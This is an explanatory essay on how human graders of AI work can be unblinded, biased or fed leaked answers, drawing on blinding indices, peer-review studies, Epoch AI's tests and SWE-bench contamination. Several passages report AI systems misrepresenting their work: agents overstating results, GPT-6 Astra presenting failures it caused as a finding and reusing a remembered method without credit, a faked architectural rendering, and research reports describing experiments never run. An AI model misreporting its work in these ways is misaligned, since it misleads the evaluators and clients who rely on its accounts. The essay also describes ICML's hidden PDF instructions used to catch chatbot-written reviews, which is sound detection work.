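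An easier precaution is to set the format before anyone starts writing. If the analysts and the AI receive the same template and word limit, each still produces its own work, and nobody has to edit it afterwards. In the study of hospital interviews, a word limit could have prevented the large difference in length between the human analysis and GPT-4o's. The limit has a drawback too, because deciding how much to write is part of the job, and graders could no longer see who does it well.

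### Asking graders to guess

None of these remedies is certain to work, so the firm should test whether its graders are still blind. The usual test is to ask them, for each report, whether they think an analyst or the AI wrote it, with "don't know" as a third answer. The statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed a way to summarise the answers in 2004. Bang's blinding index is calculated separately for each group of items:

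index = share of correct guesses − share of incorrect guesses

The "don't know" answers stay in the total. If Lind guesses "AI" for 30 of the AI's 50 reports, "analyst" for 10 and "don't know" for 10, the index is 30/50 − 10/50, or 0.4. A value of 1 means every guess was right, 0 is what random guessing would give on average, and −1 means every guess was wrong.

*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives 0.2 or 0.3 as common limits for acceptable blinding, but describes these cutoffs as ad hoc. The 0.4 is also imprecise, since with 50 independent guesses its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.62.

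An index of 0.4 for the AI's reports doesn't show that Lind can tell the two groups apart. For that, the firm also needs Lind's guesses about the analysts' reports. The last two columns below show two possible results:

| Lind's guess | AI's reports | Analysts' reports, if Lind can tell | Analysts' reports, if Lind suspects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Analyst | 10 | 30 | 10 |
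| Don't know | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bang's index | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

If Lind suspects everything, the guesses are the same for both groups and contain no information about who wrote what. Adding the two indices shows whether Lind can tell, since the sum is 0.8 if Lind can and 0 if Lind can't. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who had fake acupuncture also thought theirs was real, so the sum was only 0.19.

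Two medical studies of AI have used the index, with reassuring results. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed initial measurements of heart function made by an AI or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist). They guessed the source correctly for 32% of the scans and incorrectly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. The indices for the two groups were 0.075 and 0.088. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists judged whether an AI or a junior radiologist had supplied the diagnostic material on newborns' brain scans. The indices were 0.007 and −0.031.

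The cardiologists weren't perfectly blind. When they committed to a guess, they were right 57% of the time, which is too often to be luck over nearly 2,000 guesses. But they had far less idea of the source than the diabetes specialists, who identified it in 80.7% of their ratings of written advice. That corresponds to an average index of about 0.61 if those specialists had to choose one source or the other. A measurement or a scan probably offers fewer clues than a page of advice.

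"Don't know" answers make any of these figures harder to interpret. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* notes that people may choose "don't know" to appear balanced when they do have a belief. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* adds that organisers can increase the number of such answers by telling people to choose another option only if they are quite sure. That would push Bang's index towards zero without improving the blinding, and it would improve the older James index even more, because that index counts "don't know" as the best possible answer.

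In *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, researchers pressed surgical patients who had answered "don't know" to guess which treatment they had received. Bang's index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. Each group had only 13 patients, so a few answers could produce these changes. Still, the firm could easily let graders answer "don't know" and then ask for their best guess.

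### What a correct guess means

The main objection to these tests is that a correct guess doesn't prove bias. Lind may guess "AI" because a report is poor. In that case, Lind's low opinion of the report led to the guess, and blinding may have worked during scoring.

Tests of blinding are also hard to interpret in medical trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, doesn't require them. It explains that patients and doctors often know the outcome, so their guesses about which treatment was given may reflect that outcome rather than a failure of blinding.

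*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a result can influence people's guesses about which treatment they received. Women trying to conceive had either a minor procedure on the lining of the womb or a sham version. The researchers randomly chose whether to ask each woman which she had received early in the trial or at the end, when she knew whether she was pregnant. The procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy. Yet at the end, all nine women who had conceived after the real procedure guessed that they had received it. Among women who had the sham, five of the eight who had conceived guessed that they had received the real procedure, compared with 15 of the 62 who had not conceived.

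Blinding had already failed when the women made their early guesses, before pregnancy could affect their answers. Bang's index was 0.60 for those who had the real procedure, and many of them said they could tell from the pain. Asking early let the researchers separate the effect of this clue from the effect of the outcome.

A grader can't be asked at an equivalent early point, because Lind discovers a report's style and quality in the same reading. The firm can only choose whether to ask before or after scoring. The radiologists guessed before making their own diagnosis, so they began it with the question of AI in mind. The cardiologists guessed after finishing each scan. Asking afterward can't affect the score just given, but a grader who has answered the question once may look for clues in every later item.

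It is safer to wait until all the scores are final, then show graders the reports again and ask who did the work. Graders should not know in advance that the question is coming. A sample of the reports would be enough for a rough check. The firm should also ask for reasons. "It never says 'I'" suggests that the grader guessed from style, while "the totals are wrong" suggests a guess based on quality. People don't always know why they believe something, so the reasons are useful but not conclusive.

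The firm may then compare the AI's scores according to who graders guessed had written each report. This can show a large gap that looks like a penalty for seeming artificial, even if graders score without bias. Suppose 25 of the AI's reports deserve an 8 and 25 deserve a 4, and graders score them all correctly. Because they believe that AI work tends to be poor, they guess "AI" for 20 of the weak reports and five of the strong ones, and "analyst" for the rest. The reports they attributed to AI then average 4.8, while those they attributed to an analyst average 7.2.

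| | Strong reports | Weak reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders guess "AI" | 5 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Graders guess "analyst" | 20 | 5 | 7.2 |

The gap is 2.4 points, although no guess affected any score. Bang's index for these reports is 0, because half the guesses are right and half are wrong. Real graders may well guess this way. Ramos notes that evaluators often mistook AI-written documents for human work and also considered them better.

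A fairer comparison uses two graders' scores for the same report. If Lind guesses "AI" and Okafor guesses "analyst", Lind's lower score can't be due to the report's true quality, which is the same for both. After allowing for Lind's general severity, the firm could check whether the grader who guesses "AI" tends to give the lower score. That pattern still wouldn't prove that the guess lowers the score, because something else could cause both, such as Lind's distrust of the forecasting method in report 17.

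These comparisons can still help rule out a large bias. If graders' guesses have little to do with the true source, any bias based on those guesses will mostly add noise rather than favour one group. If graders can tell the groups apart but score a report about the same whichever source they suspect, a large bias is unlikely, unless two effects cancel out. The firm would need a label experiment to show that belief about the source changes scores.

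### The Sakana workshop test

Graders may also look for AI work because the organisers have told them to expect it. In 2025 the company Sakana AI tested whether papers written entirely by AI could pass peer review at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Buntz (2025) reports in *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review* that three of the 43 submissions were fully AI-generated. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three passed, with an average rating of 6.33 against a threshold of 6.

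The reviewers knew the purpose of the test but not the source of each paper. Telling them the purpose was more honest than keeping it secret, but it may have affected their scores for every paper, including those written by humans.

A warning can make people much better at spotting AI. In one study that Ramos reviewed, people who knew their conversation partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. Only 21 people took part, and a conversation offers different clues from a research paper, so the effect at the workshop could be much larger or smaller.

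Less skilled reviewers might mostly suspect the wrong papers. If the workshop's reviewers had detected AI text only as well as Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers, they would have suspected about two of the three AI papers and 21 of the 40 human ones. At the experienced readers' rates, they would have suspected nearly all the AI papers and only one human paper. Both estimates probably overstate the false alarms, because half the articles in that experiment were AI-written and reviewers who expect only a few AI papers should suspect fewer. But when AI papers are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms puts much of the suspicion on human authors.

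If the warning made reviewers harsher towards every paper, the ranking wouldn't change, but fewer papers would reach the fixed threshold of 6. If it made them harsher only towards papers they suspected, the ranking could change too. Some reviewers may also have overcompensated and been too generous. The paper's average was so close to the threshold that any of these effects could have decided the result. If three reviewers rated the paper, one point less from one of them would have lowered the average to exactly 6.

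The result shows that an AI-written paper could get past reviewers who had been warned to expect some. This is slightly more impressive if the warning made them stricter and slightly less so if it made them more lenient, but nobody can tell which happened without a comparison group of unwarned reviewers. A future workshop could warn a random half of its reviewers and have both halves review the same papers. The unwarned half would be taking part in an experiment without knowing it, so the organisers would need reviewers to give general consent beforehand, in terms that didn't mention AI.

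## How blinded graders can agree and still be wrong

Suppose the consulting firm hires ten new graders for the 100 reports, and none of them can tell who wrote what. All ten prefer longer reports with more headings and charts. The AI writes twelve pages where an analyst writes six. If each grader gives an extra point for every three pages, the AI gets two points more than the analysts for length alone, so it wins by a point even if the analysts' reports are really a point better.

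The graders' scores would agree closely, and a blinding index would be near zero. Ten more graders with the same taste would reach the same result.

### Why agreement is only a ceiling

Low agreement does limit how accurate scores can be. Treat each score as the sum of true quality, a bias that all graders share, and the grader's own errors, and assume that the three are unrelated. With V for variance, as before:

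reliability = [V(quality) + V(shared bias)] / V(score)

(correlation with quality)² = V(quality) / V(score)

Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging gives:

(correlation with quality)² = reliability × V(quality) / [V(quality) + V(shared bias)]

The last fraction can't be more than 1, so the correlation between scores and true quality can't exceed the square root of the reliability. In the diabetes study, the average of three specialists had a reliability of 0.53, which limits the correlation to at most 0.73. Reliability doesn't set a minimum for the correlation, so even perfectly reliable scores can have almost no correlation with quality if the shared bias is large enough.

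The table compares two invented panels, both grading work whose quality has a variance of 1. In the first panel, the graders' shared taste for length has a variance of 3 and each grader's own errors have a variance of 1. In the second, the graders share no bias, but each grader's own errors have a variance of 3.

| Graders averaged | Shared taste: reliability | Shared taste: correlation with quality | No shared taste: reliability | No shared taste: correlation with quality |
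|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One grader from the second panel, with a low reliability of 0.25, tracks quality as well as an unlimited number of graders from the first. A firm that chose its graders by how well they agreed would therefore hire the first panel, whose scores track quality less well.

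In human work, length is a rough clue to effort and so has some relation to quality. An analyst who writes twelve pages has often done more analysis than one who writes six. Length is a much poorer clue for an AI system, which can add six pages with almost no extra work. Graders who learned from human reports to treat length as a sign of quality may therefore misjudge the AI's.

### Biases that survive blinding

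Most direct tests of whether graders of AI work prefer longer answers have used AI judges or members of the public voting on chatbot answers, not experts. GDPval offers some indirect evidence about experts' taste for polish. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), professionals in its blind tests rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a human expert's on 47.6% of tasks, the best result for any model. Formatting accounted for much of its lead over GPT-5, which was more accurate. This doesn't prove bias, since clients do care how a slide looks. But the ranking depended on how much weight the professionals gave to appearance, and hiding the models' names did not change that weight.

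The firm could test its own graders by having an editor pad 20 of the reports with headings and repetition. For each report, half the graders would score the original and half the padded version. Any increase in score for the padded versions would be bias, because they contain no new content.

A confident tone is harder to study, because experts may be right to trust a writer who has good reason to be sure. Experiments on tone have mostly used lay readers, who tend to notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers. It is unclear whether specialists resist this better, but AI systems do overstate their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI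 "will claim otherwise". They could measure the gain directly, but a grader with only the agent's write-up would have had to recognize the overstatement from the text.

Reading order can also make graders agree on a wrong score. If report 17 comes straight after the worst report in the pile, the contrast might add half a point to its score. When all ten graders read the reports in the same order, they all add that half point, and it looks like agreement about quality. If each grader reads in a different random order, the contrast helps different reports for different graders and mostly averages out, so agreement falls but the average becomes more accurate. The recent evidence on order in scoring AI work comes mainly from AI judges, some of which change their verdict when the same two answers swap places. Random ordering takes so little effort that the firm has little reason to wait for better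 evidence on experts.

Some errors take longer to find than the time graders are given. Suppose a report contains a serious mistake that each of ten graders independently has a 5% chance of noticing. There is a 60% chance that all ten miss it and agree that the report is sound. There is a 32% chance that exactly one finds it, and that grader then looks unreliable because the other nine disagree.

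The evidence that AI work contains such errors comes from case reports rather than controlled experiments on graders. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* covers a later round of the Remote Labor Index, in which the best agent passed 16.1% of projects. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed. A grader could catch this only by opening the model in the right software and inspecting its geometry. Architects who looked only at the picture might all have approved the project.

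Graders can miss even more when they score written research. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems set by specialists at US national laboratories. About 114 of the 135 resulting reports failed a check of scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the system had not done. Some also gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. The count is rough, because an AI judge did the checking and scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality in only about two-thirds of cases. Still, even an expert in plasma physics can't tell from a plausible description of results that the experiment was never run, so graders need the logs and enough time to read them.

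Finally, graders who have a reference beside them may reward work for resembling it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both ask graders to compare the AI's work with a professional's, and a good solution that takes a different approach can look like a mistake beside the professional's. An organiser could test for this by giving half the graders one good reference and the other half a different one, then checking whether the same work gets different scores. Without such a test, a high score may mean only that the AI chose the same approach as the person who supplied the reference.

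### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Another way to set a standard, besides using a reference, is to ask whether an employer would accept the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this in a pilot for *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems three tasks from his own work and judged the results by whether he would use them. He rejected all three, including an article by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked acceptable on the surface. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all, the article still had so many small faults that he preferred to start again.

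By then, as Ho points out, newer models had already matched professionals on GDPval. The two results are compatible because GDPval's graders chose between finished pieces of work, while Ho had to put his name to the article and would have had to repair every error in it. He also knew that an AI had written it, which may explain some of his dissatisfaction.

Epoch ran a larger test in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Each model had about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt per task, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to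 the model. Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

They also warn that the items a model meets may be the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader could mark the items for running an experiment and reporting a finding as met, even though the low limit had caused the failures.

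The average also depends on which tasks are included. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. This keeps the test useful for tracking what AI can't yet do, but it lowers the average. The 65% is therefore not an estimate of how well AI does Epoch's work as a whole.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and none of the six met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, although the two were nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

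The 17-point gap between the models may partly be luck. If the November test also had 11 tasks, and the gap typically varied by 30 points from task to task, the typical error in the average gap would be 30/√11, or about nine points. A 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to almost 40. Even if Epoch's staff agreed on every score, that interval would not narrow much.

If the gap is real, it shows how much a ranking depends on the standard. In the same week, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work that gives partial credit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in that result, and the comparison wasn't quite even, since Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113. But both rankings could be right, because Epoch judged the work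 by what it expects of its own employees, and a law firm or a bank might expect something else. In the October test, for example, Hong and colleagues marked down Fable 5.1's crowded chart in comparison with an Epoch designer's clean, simple one, but some clients would want all the detail.

Epoch's short accounts of the October and November tests don't mention blinding, so it is safest to treat the scores as unblinded. If Epoch's staff grade all AI work harshly, perhaps because the tasks are their own jobs, that could help explain why no model met the standard, but it wouldn't explain the 17-point gap. A preference for one company's models would mainly distort the gap. Hiding which model produced each piece would have guarded against that preference with little effort, even if the graders could tell that an AI had done the work.

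### Experts who graded answers to their own questions

An expert who has already worked on a question can find errors that other graders miss, but may also want a particular answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) accepted that risk in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was how far people can control a language model's persona, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table have drifted from the kind a model can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and rented processors for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

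| | Persona paper | Data-drift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In the data-drift project, the agent tried six approaches within 14 hours, rejected them all, and argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts to a general claim.

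Nguyen had spent months on the same problem and knew how many possibilities the agent had left untried. A blinded conference reviewer might have accepted the negative result. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, and many of them review work outside their speciality. Their decisions are also not very repeatable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

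The authors had a serious stake in the grades, though. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen a different way to answer each question. Those who graded also co-authored the study that reported the grades. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the study's core team, co-wrote the original data-drift paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. According to AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of two of the study's leaders, the idea for the method came from co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, where two of the graders work.

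Resemblance to the authors' own work may also have influenced their judgments. They liked the agents' first hypotheses, which they said were similar to their own early approaches, and disliked what came later. The early ideas may have been better, or the authors may have been slow to recognise good approaches that differed from their own.

Bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections. If the top half of the six-point scale means acceptance, bias would have had to take two points off the persona paper and three off the data-drift paper to turn acceptances into rejections. Both papers also ran past the conference's nine-page limit, a fault that doesn't depend on anyone's sympathies and for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. An AI reviewer that saw only each finished paper never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same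 objections as the authors. Kirgis and colleagues concede that this reviewer might have rejected anything, since they had no good paper to test it on. Its usual verdict was a weak rejection, milder than the authors', which could mean that the authors understood the papers better or that they were less charitable.

I think the authors' expertise outweighs their stake for the narrow conclusion that these two papers fell short, because they gave specific reasons that another specialist can check. So far outsiders can do this fully only for the persona paper, because Kirgis and colleagues are withholding the agent's data-drift paper until the original is public. The scores are much weaker evidence about AI research in general. They cover only two questions, and because each paper got a single score, nobody can calculate how well graders would agree.

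In a fairer version, the authors would grade two unlabelled answers, one from the agent and one from a human team that had never seen their paper. If they rejected both, they might be too attached to their own method. This would take a lot of work, because the human team would have to do the research. It would be easier to add a grader who specialises in the same subject and has no connection to the study.

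### "Independent experts agree, so the score is right"

People rarely set this argument out in full, but it needs something like these premises:

1. The experts judged the work independently.
2. They agreed more often than luck and their usual pass rates would explain.
3. What they were all responding to was the quality of the work.
4. That quality is the one the conclusion is about.

Graders are usually called independent if they didn't see each other's scores, but they can still make the same mistakes. Suppose half the reports are good, and each grader passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If the graders' errors are unrelated, the odds that a report is good after three passes are 64 to 1. If they always err together, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as after one pass. No two experts are wholly independent, but agreement between them still improves the odds unless their errors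 are identical. This is a reason to recruit graders with different training. Agreement between a banker and an engineer would be stronger evidence than agreement between two bankers from the same firm.

Graders can often agree by luck when nearly all the work passes or nearly all of it fails, and most of it failed in the first Remote Labor Index results. A defender of the scores can answer this objection completely by publishing the full counts of verdicts and a suitable agreement coefficient.

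Quality is only one possible explanation for agreement beyond chance. The ten graders who liked long reports would agree far more often than chance predicts because they were all responding to length. A shared standard isn't a bias merely because graders share it. Experts learn from their training to distrust a conclusion drawn from six examples, and a good panel needs that training. But they can also learn from it to admire a particular kind of chart, and you can't tell from their scores alone whether they share a sound standard or a bias. You can test for this by padding reports, planting errors in them, or waiting to see whether the forecasts come true.

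Even if graders recognise quality, it may not be the kind that the conclusion concerns. A blinded panel might agree that an AI's report is well argued, and a company might then advertise that the AI can replace an analyst. If the company only wants to know whether experts like Okafor and Lind would accept the report, agreement among a representative panel nearly settles the question. But if it wants to know whether a client who follows the report will make money, ten experts can agree and all be wrong.

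## Leaked tasks, answers and results

Removing the authors' names from the firm's 100 reports does not prevent leaks. The AI may have read an analyst's published report on the same question during training, and so have already seen an answer. A colleague may tell Lind that the AI wrote the even-numbered reports, or let slip the scores Okafor gave them. Okafor may paste a confidential report into a chatbot to get a summary, and the firm then no longer controls who can read it.

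### Answers that reach the model

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Each comes from a bug report in an open-source project and includes the programmer's fix, plus hidden tests that a correct fix should pass. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped reporting scores on the set because many of the tests were faulty and models had seen some of the problems or fixes during training.

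OpenAI first noticed the leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the problem statement didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software introduced the setting.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, over 15 rounds, to find out what they could recall. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact correction to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them during questioning, so OpenAI used another AI model to check the strongest cases of recall for such leaks. All three models remembered some problems, but OpenAI published examples without a count, so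 nobody can work out how many points memory added to a score.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in the tests for about 82 of them (59.4%). A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 83.6% on the Verified set. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), from the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and calls the benchmark a reliable proxy for coding skill. If that score is for the Verified set, the model passed at least 50 or so of the faulty problems. It may have remembered the fixes, or used each project's conventions to guess what the tests required, which is a real skill. Clark could still be right that AI systems now code very well, even if this benchmark no longer measures how well.

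Leakage also became a problem for the test in which Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training method. The human method they used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not been trained on the SDPO paper. But before the write-up was finished, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included it. The agents had no internet access during the test, but that does not prevent leakage through training data.

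Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it never mentioned SDPO or said that it had started from existing work. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory, partly because Astra had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Knowing the answer was not enough for either model to fully solve the task.

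A blinded grader who read only the write-up could easily have credited Astra with a discovery, because the method improved the results and nothing in the write-up showed where the idea came from. Blinding also removes a clue, since a grader who doesn't know which model did the work can't compare the model's training date with the paper's publication date. A specialist might recognise SDPO but couldn't tell from the write-up whether the model had remembered it or found it independently. If the grader has the human solution as a reference, a remembered answer may score well because it matches.

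Disagreement between graders wouldn't expose the leak either. Suppose the AI remembers good answers to 10 of the firm's 50 questions, and each of those reports gains three points. The AI's average rises by 0.6 points. Because the remembered answers make some reports better than others and graders notice, the ICC for one grader on the AI's reports rises from 0.50 to 0.58. This uses the same variances as earlier and assumes the AI is no more likely to remember easy questions than hard ones.

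### Names and results that reach the grader

Many AI conferences run their peer review on OpenReview, a website that hides the names of authors and reviewers. On 27 November 2025, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) learned of a bug that let users retrieve those names. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but ICLR reports that someone had already collected the names linked to more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total. The next morning the organisers found that one person had posted reviewers' names on 600 papers. They also received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

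The bug had existed for three weeks, since the start of the period when authors reply to reviews and reviewers may change their scores. The organisers restored every score to its value before that period. They also gave each paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Restoring the scores undid any changes made under pressure, but also those made because an author had answered an objection well. The new chairs had to judge where each discussion would have ended. In a retrospective, ICLR reports that the link between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years, and takes this as a sign that the approach worked. This is weak evidence, since the overall pattern could look normal even if many papers got the wrong decision.

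Graders may also see earlier results as a normal part of a study's design. OpenAI retracted its recommendation to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro after an audit suggested that about 30% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro were also broken. An automated filter flagged 286 problems as possibly faulty, and five engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the engineers formed their own judgment before they looked at the automated analysis.

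This was a sensible precaution, but the engineers assigned their labels only after they could see the analysis. OpenAI reports that their labels overlapped with the automated ones in 74% of cases, and some of that overlap may be due to the analysis influencing the engineers. They also reviewed only flagged problems, so an engineer who knew this had reason to expect a fault in every one. OpenAI could have asked the engineers for a first label before showing them the analysis, and included some problems that the filter had passed.

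### Confidential work that leaves through the grader

In January 2026, an attacker downloaded about 500 unpublished papers submitted to CCS 2026, a computer security conference, from the reviewing site HotCRP. HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) states that the attacker couldn't see who had written or reviewed the papers.

A grader can cause a similar loss by pasting work into a chatbot. In IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025*, a survey of physical scientists who review papers, 113 of 348 said they had used AI tools for it. Forty-six (13%) had used them to digest or summarise an article under review. The survey question didn't include the word "entire", so some of them may have pasted only a few paragraphs, but UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* presents all 46 as uploading entire manuscripts. Six people, just under 2%, said they had uploaded a full article and asked for a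 review.

The best measurements come from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which banned some reviewers from using AI and allowed others to use it to understand papers and polish their prose. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any chatbot that read it to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A review that contained both phrases was almost certainly written by a chatbot. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI submitted 795 such reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers as punishment.

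Many more reviewers probably broke the ban. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, compare the hidden phrases with an anonymous survey and with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text:

| Evidence of AI use under the ban | Share |
|---|---|
| Both hidden phrases appear | 1.5% of reviews |
| Reviewer admits it in the survey | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram doesn't classify the review as human-written | 48% of a sample of reviews |

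The phrases catch only people who upload the PDF and copy the output with little change. The survey relies on reviewers to answer honestly, and it excluded those ICML had already caught. Pangram can flag a review that a person wrote and an AI only polished. The reviewers who were allowed to use AI provide a rough cross-check. Of these, 91.5% said they had used it, but the phrases appeared in only 2.9% of their reviews. If rule-breakers were equally likely to leave the phrases in, the 1.5% rate among reviewers barred from using AI would mean that about 47% of them used it. The real figure could be higher if they took more care to hide their use, or lower if the people willing to break the ban were also the most willing to copy a whole review.

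*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that Pangram classified 21% of ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated and 43% as fully human. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it.

ICML's policies seem to have made no difference to scores. Kim, Deng and colleagues studied 940 papers, each reviewed both by people randomly assigned to the ban and by people randomly allowed to use AI. The average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). But many people in both groups used AI, so the comparison understates any effect of AI. Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% without it, a difference of 12.8 percentage points. If the ban affected scores only through this difference, AI could have raised the score by as much as 0.55 points in each review it changed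 (0.071 / 0.128). The gap in AI use was 69 percentage points in the survey, which would lower that limit to 0.10 points. Average scores also can't show whether reviewers who consulted the same chatbot made the same mistakes.

ICML allowed reviewers to upload papers only to tools that don't train on user input and that limit how long they store it. Without such limits, a paper that a grader uploads could later be used to train a model. Users can rarely check what happens to their text. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster suspected that the company had drawn on private logs of his own related work with AI tools. RBC-Ukraine, citing Gizmodo, reports that OpenAI denied that its developers or agents had direct access to users' data, but said it couldn't fully rule out the use of de-identified data from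 its products. Neither Buckmaster's suspicion nor OpenAI's response shows that a leak took place.

Test material can also leak through the companies that recruit graders. Mercor supplies human experts to several AI developers, and The Next Web (2026) reports that a breach there may have exposed the developers' instructions for labelling data. Leaked instructions for scoring a test would be nearly as useful to a model's developer as the answers.

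### What anonymity does for graders

Reviewers' anonymity normally prevents bribes and threats like those at ICLR, because authors can't put pressure on a reviewer they can't identify. It also helps a junior researcher to reject a paper by someone who may later decide on their job application.

When graders are anonymous, nobody outside the process can check who did the grading. A careless grader risks no public embarrassment, and readers can't see conflicts of interest. The study by Kirgis and colleagues named the experts who graded the agents' research papers, which is the only reason readers know that those experts had written rival papers. An author could even review their own work under a false name.

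Conferences usually compromise by hiding reviewers' names from authors but not from the organisers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that the conference keeps a list of people who break its rules and may share it with other conferences and journals. ICML could punish reviewers for using chatbots only because it could match each review to a name. This works less well when the organiser has a stake in the result, as an AI developer does when it hires experts to test its own model. The developer could publish graders' employers and conflicts of interest without their names, but in a field with few specialists those details may identify them.

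### How the defences compare

| Defence | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Keeps tasks off the web, where models could learn them | Outsiders can't check the tasks for errors |
| New tasks | Ensures that no model has seen the tasks | Each task is new only once |
| Tasks dated after training | Keeps the answers out of the model's training | Newer models may know them |
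| Split access | Withholds some answers even from the developer | The withheld part may be too small to reveal a leak |
| Records of who saw what | Shows afterwards how far a leak spread | Can't show what a person did with a file |

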